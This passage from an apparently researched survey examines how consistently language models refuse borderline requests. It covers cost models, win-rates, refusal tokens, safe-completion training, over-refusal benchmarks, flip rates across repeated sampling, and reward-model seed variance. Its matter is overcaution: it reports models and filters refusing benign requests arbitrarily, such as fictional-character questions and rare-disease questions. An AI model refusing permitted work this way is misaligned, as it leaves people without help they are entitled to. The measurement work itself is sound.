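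Other researchers have tried to control more than the mean. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, for every level of harm, the new model gives no more responses above that level than the reference model does. This prevents many mild responses from offsetting a few extremely harmful ones. But if the distribution covers all prompts together, a model that responds harmfully to 5% of prompts could respond just as harmfully to a different 5% instead and still pass.

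The same goes for limits on the worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), which studies simulated control tasks rather than language models, measures the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. On each of three navigation tasks, that average was at least 4.4 times the budget that standard methods set for the mean cost of all episodes. Limiting the worst-10% average would protect against severe failures, but it wouldn't determine which cases make up that 10%.

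| Method | What it limits or penalizes | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost | The mean |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Upper confidence bound on the average cost | The mean |
| Pandit and colleagues | Average cost above a threshold | The mean |
| *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* | Distribution of costs relative to a reference model | The share of responses at each level of harm |
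| Peng and colleagues | Every positive cost | Each response, approximately |

Even with a limit on each response, the results for borderline prompts depend on the cost model. A small error can move a response's score from −0.1 to 0.1, and separately trained cost models may put the same response on different sides of zero.

Pandit and colleagues found a close parallel to the padlock question. A user asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a basic lock. The response advised calling a locksmith or waiting, and people labeled it safe. The Safe RLHF cost model scored it 0.80, well above zero, where scores count as harmful, while their own model scored it 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

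They blame two weaknesses in the older cost model: it reacts to suspicious words, and it learns mainly from comparisons. When training compares two harmless responses, it raises the cost of the less safe one, sometimes above zero. Five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five labels marking whether a response is harmful, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. If a developer combined this cost model with a strict limit on every response, the language model would learn to consistently avoid some good answers.

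### What a win-rate leaves open

Developers often report the result of such training as a win-rate, which is also an average. Suppose a new model wins 60% of its comparisons with an old one. It might win every time on 60% of prompts and lose every time on the rest, or it might have a 60% chance of winning on each prompt.

These possibilities can involve very different decisions about whether to help. Suppose the old model always gives a vague partial answer, which judges rank below a full answer but above a refusal. A new model that always answers the same 60% of prompts fully and always refuses the other 40% has a win-rate of 60%. So does a model that chooses at random each time, answering fully with 60% probability and refusing otherwise.

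As with refusal rates, a tester can tell the two models apart only by repeating the test. When the tester compares new responses, the winner changes on 48% of prompts for the random model and on none for the other. Real judges also add variation, since they may change their minds or disagree about the same two responses. The tester therefore needs several responses per prompt and several judgments of each pair to identify the source of the variation.

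People compared responses from Pandit and colleagues' model and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model's response less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times, with 40 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the new model's win-rate is 59.5%. The paper also reports a lead of 66.6 points in Elo, a rating scale from chess, which is the same win-rate in different units. Neither number shows whether the 455 losses came from particular kinds of prompts or were spread randomly.

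The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. When GPT-4 compared harmlessness on 100 prompts, Chittepu and colleagues' method won 46% of the comparisons against Safe RLHF, tied 25% and lost 29%. Its win rate is 46% if a tie counts as zero wins and 58.5% if it counts as half a win.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

A developer can also adjust a model's refusal rate without retraining it. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adds a special marker to the start of every training response. One marker opens refusals and another opens answers, so the model learns to generate a marker and then a matching response. Before the model generates the marker, software can check the probability of the refusal marker and begin the response with it if that probability is above a cut-off, T.

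Suppose five prompts have refusal probabilities of 5%, 30%, 45%, 55% and 95%. With ordinary sampling, the model chooses the refusal marker for each prompt with that prompt's probability, which averages 46% across the five. With a cut-off of 50%, it always chooses the marker for the last two prompts and never for the others. Lowering the cut-off to 40% changes only the 45% prompt, which now always gets the marker.

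This restricts which prompts the model refuses much more than a refusal rate alone does, because only one set of 300 prompts has the highest refusal probabilities, unless there are ties. Once training has fixed the probabilities, the cut-off also removes the random choice between markers.

Retraining a model to change its refusal rate can also change which prompts it is more likely to refuse than others, which moving a cut-off can't do. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events it couldn't know about, its refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. They prevented this by also training the model on similar questions that it should answer.

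The prompts near the cut-off still matter, because many of them are harmless. Jain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 requests it should refuse, because they were unsafe or had no good answer, and 379 similar requests it should answer. With ordinary sampling, the model refused 13.3% of the requests it should have answered. A cut-off of 0.1 raised this to 22.8%. Separate markers for different types of refusal allowed finer adjustments. Applying the same cut-off to only two of five categories raised refusals in those categories by about five and eight percentage points, while refusals of requests the model should answer rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

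The markers also made the model somewhat more consistent even without a cut-off. When Jain and colleagues generated five responses to each of the 1,379 requests, the model made the same decision all five times on 87% of them, compared with 81% for a model trained without markers. But the marker doesn't fully determine the response. In another test, the two disagreed in 75 of 1,371 cases, or about 5%. In many of these, the response opened with a disclaimer about having no personal opinions but then answered the question.

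A cut-off makes decisions repeatable but doesn't justify them. A request with a refusal probability of 45% may be no more dangerous than one at 35%, and another training run might reverse their order. If the developer picks the cut-off to reach a certain refusal rate on a test set, the decision on a prompt near the cut-off also depends on which other prompts are in that set, as it does under a harm budget.

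### Grading the answer instead of the decision

OpenAI's safe-completion training gives the model more choices than refusing or answering. Yuan and colleagues first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning, where the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness grades.

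Because each response is rewarded separately, a very safe response to one prompt can't make up for a harmful response to another. A response with a severe violation gets a safety grade of zero and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. Responses with milder violations get intermediate grades, so helpfulness can still outweigh them.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The earlier policy was based on whether the user was seeking advice on doing something illegal. The new one is based on whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe the common methods of car thieves in broad terms but may not give instructions.

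Yuan and colleagues tested the change in a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an automated grader assessed the responses.

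In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, mainly because the model offered safe alternatives instead of just refusing. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and by ten on malicious ones.

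The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions about a sample of 2,000 prompts:

| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Helpfulness win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
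| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

These win-rates leave out ties, which is why they don't add up to 100%.

Partial answers can reduce how much users lose from arbitrary variation. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much detail a response gives about opening a padlock. A model that either refuses or answers fully, with equal probability, scores 0 or 10. A model that gives partial answers might score 4 or 6, also with equal probability. Both models average 5, and two attempts with either model differ half of the time. When they differ, the gap is ten points for the first model and two for the second, so an unlucky user of the second model loses much less detail.

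The developer still has to decide how much detail to allow, and that choice can be just as arbitrary. In the earlier padlock example, a general explanation scored 0.6, higher than step-by-step instructions. If the instructions' safety grade were 0.7 instead of 0.6, they would score 0.63, and the user would get them instead of the general explanation.

In response to the question about igniting fireworks material, GPT-5 refused to give currents, battery types or resistances, but it offered a model of the circuit in symbols, which the user could fill in with the manufacturer's figures. Numbers make the information easier to act on, which is a reason to draw the line between answering and refusing there. It is harder to justify drawing it exactly there rather than slightly to one side.

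Small differences in detail can also matter a lot when a person needs only one more fact to achieve a dangerous result. If the level of detail varies between samples, someone can ask several times and combine the answers.

A model that doesn't give partial help can still offer more than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive while keeping the boundary between refusing and answering. The same people are refused, but they get a better response.

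Yuan and colleagues report averages, so their results don't show whether safe-completion training made GPT-5 more consistent. But they generated four responses to each prompt and graded each one separately. The same data could show how often responses to the same prompt received different safety grades, and how much their helpfulness varied.

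## How often does one model decide the same borderline request both ways?

A model given the same request many times usually makes the same decision, but not always. Over 20 attempts per prompt, small models gave more than one kind of response to between 18% and 28% of a set of harmful prompts. Researchers also retested leading 2026 models four times on prompts that the models had already refused once. Across those four attempts, the models gave both refusals and answers to between 2% and 15% of the prompts. Both ranges depend heavily on how the researchers label the responses. Most published refusal tests can't measure this inconsistency because they collect only one response per prompt.

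### Prompts that only look harmful

The best-known tests of over-refusal use questions that resemble harmful ones but are fine to answer. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about fighting in video games or the private details of fictional characters. To catch models that answer everything, the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words as possible, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Each question's safe or unsafe label therefore follows from how it was written. Two of the researchers labeled each response by hand as an answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal, and they agreed on at least 93.8% of responses for every model.

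Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, or 16 questions, and 13 of those were among the 25 about fictional characters. It did discuss the immigration status of Garfield, a cartoon cat. It is hard to think of a reason for fully refusing those 13 questions but not the other 12, so a single response per question can reveal this kind of arbitrariness.

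Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, automated the work and produced 80,000 prompts:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, such as privacy and violence.
2. The same model rewrites each one into five prompts that should sound harmful but be safe to answer.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro vote on whether each new prompt is safe.
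4. If the majority calls a prompt toxic, another model answers it and the three judge the answer instead. If they find the answer safe, the prompt goes into the benchmark after all.

The vote matched expert labels 93% of the time, but it passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of the accepted ones would be toxic. That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000. Toxic prompts are especially likely to be in the benchmark's hard subset, about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest models refused, so some of the refusals counted there as over-refusals may be correct.

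Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on the hard subset and on about 600 toxic prompts. The rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures. So most models were safer only because they refused more prompts of both kinds. Over three releases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

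By August 2026, XSTest had become too easy to separate the leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Til Jordan, 2026) tested six models widely used that year, and none refused in its own words more than 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the rate of such refusals ranged from 6.2% to 32.8%.

### Nineteen models, one set of prompts

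Models still differ widely in specialized fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests formed 47 sets of three, and each set kept the same type of task but changed the target. The first request involved a human protein and the second a protein from a dangerous microbe. The third, which the researchers call "dual-use", involved a toxin or a target from a microbe under the strictest controls. Strict refusal rates, which leave out partial help, ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

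A high refusal rate did not mean that a model refused the right requests. Weidener and colleagues measured how well models distinguished between the two kinds of request with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use targets minus the refusal rate on human proteins. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing.

| Model | Refusal rate, all prompts | Human proteins | Dual-use targets | J |
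|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first by refusal rate but thirteenth by J, while Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many more requests about human proteins than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Its refusal rate was 16 points higher, and its J was about two thirds lower.

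J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although those prompts also describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore replaced the dual-use prompts with 15 that any cautious model should refuse and recalculated J. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92. The ranking thus depends on which requests a model ought to refuse, and people disagree about that for borderline prompts.

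### Why one response per prompt isn't enough

Neither one response per prompt nor a steady overall refusal rate is enough to distinguish the Coin model from the List model. Cui and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, found that Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on the hard subset stayed between 85.4% and 87.4%, and concluded that its responses had remained consistent. But a model that refused each prompt with 85.5% probability would produce nearly the same rates, and two attempts at the same prompt would have different outcomes 25% of the time.

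Two models can have similar overall refusal rates but refuse different items. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text environments, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.4% of about 1,630 items and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.9%. But Opus refused 295 code items and 53 game items, while Fable refused 374 and 11, so they must have made different decisions on at least 121 items.

RefusalBench allows a closer look at randomness within a model, because Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made different decisions in only 6 of 703 matched trials, or 0.9%. This also limits how often each version can have disagreed with itself. If the two versions refuse a prompt with probabilities p and r, they disagree with each other with probability

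p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

Two attempts at the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first version and 2r(1 − r) for the second. The average of these equals the probability that the two versions disagree minus (p − r)², so it can't exceed that probability. Apart from sampling error, then, the two versions changed their decisions between attempts on no more than about 0.9% of prompts on average. Both refused a third of the requests about human proteins, so they must have refused largely the same ones every time, as the List model does.

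A filter separate from the models may explain this consistency. The judges recorded safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's four models. On the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, all of Anthropic's refusals came from a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the results to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not to the models alone.

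### Twenty attempts at 876 prompts

*The Instability of Safety* (Erik Larsen, December 2025, revised October 2026) measures how often models' decisions change. Larsen gave four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Each seed fixes the random draws in one response, not those in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full help.

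The flip rate here counts any change among these three labels. Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index for each prompt:

number of responses with the most common label / number of responses

If all 20 responses are refusals, the index is 1. If 16 are refusals and four give full help, the index is 0.8, and two responses picked at random differ about a third of the time. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures how much the responses vary, while the flip rate and ambiguity count one unusual response in 20 the same as an even split.

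| Model | Flip rate, temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Flip rate, all 20 attempts | Unstable prompts, all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |

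Stability varied widely with the subject of the request. Copyright requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Self-harm requests had an average index of 0.990, and none were unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, while it is less clear whether reproducing a protected text does harm. This fits the theory of RLHF, in which a trained model still sometimes refuses and sometimes answers when the rewards for the two are close. The comparison is rough, though, because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found only 15 about self-harm.

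Some of the flips come from the judge. For two of the models, a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the same responses and agreed with Claude 89.1% of the time. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error may not explain the whole drop, since judges also tend to disagree about responses that are themselves ambiguous.

A stricter check uses only prompts for which all five responses at temperature 0 had exactly the same text, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge, Claude. Claude gave mixed labels on one of 643 such prompts for Llama, but on nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. If Claude were equally inconsistent on all of Qwen 2.5's prompts, its inconsistency alone would produce about 51 flips, and the study counted only 81 at that temperature. Much of Qwen 2.5's apparent variation at temperature 0 may therefore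 come from the judge.

The flip rate also depends on how one counts partial help. Averaged over the four models, the rate is 24.9% when partial help is a separate label, 17.8% when it counts as full help and 11.4% when it counts as refusal. The 11.4% figure is the share of prompts that got full help at least once but not every time, so someone who tries one of these again may get everything they asked for.

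Most of the 876 prompts are plainly harmful, and the models refused them between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. The flip rates therefore don't measure how often a model would change its decision on a borderline request such as the padlock question. The copyright results suggest it would do so more often. Larsen also reports that prompts were less stable when they got full help more often. This is partly arithmetic, because when a model refuses most prompts nearly every time, a prompt can be unstable only if it sometimes gets another response.

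A single response still predicted Llama's usual behavior fairly well. It matched the most common of 20 labels on 92.5% of prompts, and using three responses raised this to 95.1%. At a fixed temperature of 1, a single response matched the most common of five labels on 90.3% of prompts.

### Flips caused by the server

At temperature 0, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice, the text can vary because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a difference this small can reverse their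 order and the rest of the response may then change, so other users' requests can affect whether the model answers a borderline prompt.

In the first experiment of *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which used three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, changes in batching altered 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% of those on ordinary test questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were refusals worded differently, which the automatic scorer had mislabeled. After this correction, the flip rate was about 0.16%.

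Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the label had changed before. The label changed again in 22 of them with standard software, and in none with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch. This is good evidence that batch dependence causes the changes, but 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common they are, because the cases were chosen for having changed before.

In a larger comparison of 15 models, the share of changed labels ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Batching affected safety prompts about as often as ordinary questions, and answers turned into refusals about twice as often as the reverse (159 times against 81). The best predictor of label changes was how often a model's text changed at all. The type of safety training made no detectable difference.

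These rates are far below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature 0. The two studies used different models, labels and numbers of attempts, so the gap has no single explanation. Nobody read Larsen's flips one by one, a step that eliminated nearly three quarters of Kadadekar's.

Such flips can also go unnoticed in the total number of refusals. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0 changed between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts, but the changes in the two directions nearly canceled out.

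If a model's calculations didn't depend on the batch, its decisions at temperature 0 would be repeatable, though no better justified. Its decisions at higher temperatures would still vary because of random sampling, which caused most of the variation in Larsen's study.

### Repeated questions to the leading models of 2026

Til Jordan's test from August 2026 covers much stronger models, at the default settings that ordinary users get. Jordan first sent each model 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, once each. Jordan then took the prompts that a model had refused, left out those from collections of harmful requests, and sent the rest to that model four more times each. Two judge models labeled every response, and a response counted only if they agreed. The table includes prompts with at least three responses that counted.

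| Model | Refused prompts asked again | Both refused and answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 | 15.0% |

Most refusals were quite stable, even though many of these prompts were fine to answer. Models may vary more than the table shows, because four attempts can easily miss an occasional answer. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time will refuse it four times in a row 81% of the time. The last column also omits prompts that a model refused at first and then answered in every later attempt. Til Jordan didn't repeat prompts that the model happened to answer on the first try.

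Which responses are counted matters even more. Judges disagree most about borderline responses, which the table tends to leave out. Under other reasonable rules, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. Under the most permissive rule, every model's share is between 21.8% and 34.5%. Til Jordan therefore treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude and warns against using them to rank the models.

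The test also covers only refusals the model itself wrote. For Opus 5, a separate filter blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts, while the model refused 790. A user may see little difference between the two, but repeating the question is less likely to help if a filter blocked it. Results in *RefusalBench* and *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also support this. In the latter, Anthropic's service blocked 1,115 of 1,122 questions from a test on rare diseases before Fable 5 had written anything, while three other models refused none. These refusals were almost perfectly consistent, but it is hard to see a good reason for them.

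A strong model can also be close to random on a particular prompt. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudoscientific statement about human populations. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and gave a score in the others, much like the Coin model, which also refuses 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1's decision depended on the interface. It refused in all 15 runs on its website but gave the same score in every run through the API.

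Consistency also varies between models on tasks unrelated to refusal. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measured how consistently models gave the same survey answers across ten runs at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both surveys. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

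Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that people want varied output from a model when they ask for stories or ideas, but want it to behave the same way every time when safety is at stake. A developer who lowers the temperature to make refusals more consistent may therefore also make the model's stories more alike.

### The same request in other words

Users rarely repeat a question word for word, so differences in wording may affect them more than random draws do. In *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, Ganesh (2025) applies predictive multiplicity to this problem by comparing different versions of a prompt on a single model, rather than equally accurate models. Prompt multiplicity occurs when these versions produce about the same overall accuracy but different individual answers. Earlier research on "prompt sensitivity" mostly looked for the most accurate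 version, so it could miss changes in individual answers that cancel out in the overall accuracy.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured the effect in 16 older open models on tests of factual knowledge. They used the definition of ambiguity from fair classification, with versions of the prompt in place of models. On a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options:

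| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between versions | Questions with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

The two models are equally accurate, and the order of the options hardly affects the accuracy of either. But changing the order changes Llama 2's answer on about twice as many questions as it does the other model's. The two models' errors also call for different remedies. A user can discover an unstable answer by asking the question again in another form, but this doesn't distinguish a stable error from knowledge.

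These percentages don't carry over to refusals. A model that doesn't know a medical fact has to guess among several options, and their order can easily affect the guess. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because free text would require a judge, which would add errors.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) did test refusals, by sending reworded harmful requests to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For some kinds of request, mainly for harmful text such as extortion notes, rewording changed more than 20% of the refusals. When the request was for working malware, rewording never turned either model's refusal into help. As in Larsen's study, decisions were most stable when the harm was clearest.

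The wording of a system prompt can matter more than the wording of the question. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their protein requests. The refusal rates of two Claude models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three models from other developers moved by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Some of this variation may be justified if the new instructions gave the models a reason to be more or less careful. But users usually can't see the system prompt, so they couldn't distinguish the effect of a change in its wording from chance.

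## Do repeated training runs decide the same prompts differently?

Repeated training runs produce different decisions on some prompts. Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can have nearly equal overall scores and still disagree about individual cases. The disagreement tends to be larger when researchers repeat pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, than when they repeat only the later stages. Most of the evidence comes from reward models, classifiers and mathematics problems. There is little evidence about refusals, and most of it consists of totals rather than results for individual prompts.

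The seeds in this research are training seeds, unlike the sampling seeds in *The Instability of Safety*.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

In RLHF, the language model learns from a reward model's scores, so chance differences between reward models can affect what it learns to refuse. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured these differences in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, a small language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the two tasks that used human preferences, the 25 models' accuracy at predicting which of two responses people preferred had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

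Each reward model then picked the best of several new responses to the same prompt. The results below are for the largest size, with 3 billion parameters:

| Task | Average accuracy | Responses to choose from | Same choice, different pretraining | Same choice, shared pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 69.2% | 2 | 81% | 86% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.2% | 16 | 44% | 55% |
| Summaries | 71.4% | 2 | 78% | 86% |
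| Summaries | 71.4% | 16 | 40% | 57% |

Two reward models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. That may matter little to users, since several of the responses may be almost equally good. When choosing between two responses, which is closer to choosing between refusing and answering, the reward models picked different ones on about a fifth of prompts. However, none of the tasks was designed to test refusals.

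As reinforcement learning on the summary task went on, pairs of reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the language model's new responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Training moves the language model toward responses that one particular reward model scores highly. These responses become less like the ones people compared, so the human judgments provide less guidance on how to score them.

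Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan looked at safety prompts among others. For *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, they trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models scored pairs of responses from a public test collection on a scale from 1 to 20. In each pair, one response was the accepted answer and the other a rejected one. The table gives the average variance across the ten models:

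| Type of prompt | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of its lead over the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The last column matters more for decisions. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt two points higher than another does, both still rank the responses the same way. On safety prompts, much of the variation in scores came from uniform shifts like this, but the lead still had a variance of 1.56, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. On reasoning prompts, the lead hardly varied.

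These variances don't show how often the ten models preferred opposite responses. A standard deviation of 1.2 points will almost never reverse the preference if the accepted response leads by eight points on average, but it often will if the lead is half a point. The study may also understate the variation, because it seems to leave out differences in pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, describes an ensemble of ten reward models that all started from one small pretrained model, Gemma-2B-IT.

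Even a small disagreement between reward models can substantially change the refusal rate on a borderline prompt. If one reward model scores refusing the padlock question 0.1 higher than answering it and another scores it 0.1 lower, the RLHF formula gives refusal rates of 73% and 27%, assuming β = 0.1 and a starting refusal rate of 50%.

### What combining reward models repairs

One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging five models divides the error variance by five. Typical errors of ±0.1 in the padlock margin then shrink to about ±0.045, and the two refusal rates become 61% and 39%.

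Errors are less independent when the reward models share their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then compared the picks with the starting model's summaries. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining. These win rates measure quality as judged by a larger reward model, not whether two separately built ensembles would make the same choices.

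Averaging the reward models in an ensemble can't remove errors they all share. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, roughly 50% were, because the reward models all tended to reward lists. On the summary task, the summaries became twice as long. If every reward model gave extra credit to refusals that mention a locksmith, an ensemble would too, and every training run would produce a model that refuses the padlock question for the same bad reason. The decision would no longer depend on the seed, but it would still be arbitrary in the sense that nothing justifies it.

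Banerjee and colleagues propose using the disagreement itself. Their method in the 2025 paper keeps the language model closer to its starting behavior wherever the reward models disagree. In its ideal form, a response's starting probability is multiplied by

exp(r/(βσ²))

where r is the average reward and σ² is the variance across reward models. They trained 80 models with this method and 80 in the ordinary way for each of several combinations of language model and reward model. The average reward varied less among the 80 models trained with their method.

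For a borderline prompt, this reduces the between-run part of the variance but increases the within-prompt part, so training runs become more alike while each run becomes less predictable. Suppose σ² is 4 for both refusing and answering the padlock question. The two runs with margins of +0.1 and −0.1 now refuse 56% and 44% of the time instead of 73% and 27%. The gap between them shrinks from 46 percentage points to 12, but two attempts with the same model now decide differently 49% of the time, up from 39%.

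### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. For every pair of seeds, they counted how many individual predictions matched. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Predictions that differ between two runs |
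|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 points | 3.2% |
| QQP: do two questions ask the same thing? | 92.0% | 0.07 points | 4.0% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 points | 5.2% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 points | 20.9% |
| COPA: which cause or effect is more likely? | 73.2% | 12.83 points | 32.4% |

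On QQP, accuracy barely changed between runs, yet two runs disagreed on 4% of predictions. As in Jordan's image experiments, changes from right to wrong nearly canceled out changes from wrong to right. The runs still made mostly the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong on 8% of QQP's question pairs would disagree on 16% if they had no mistakes in common.

COPA's accuracy varied so much between seeds that some runs must have learned the task much better than others. A developer would notice this from overall accuracy alone, but would miss the changes on QQP or BoolQ.

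Training runs with the same overall score can also differ on particular groups of questions. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical events, reports two runs of the same preference training that both scored 57.2% overall. They scored 65.0% and 66.5% on questions involving three events, and 57.0% and 55.0% on questions involving four. With another training method, two runs scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions but had the same score on the six-event questions.

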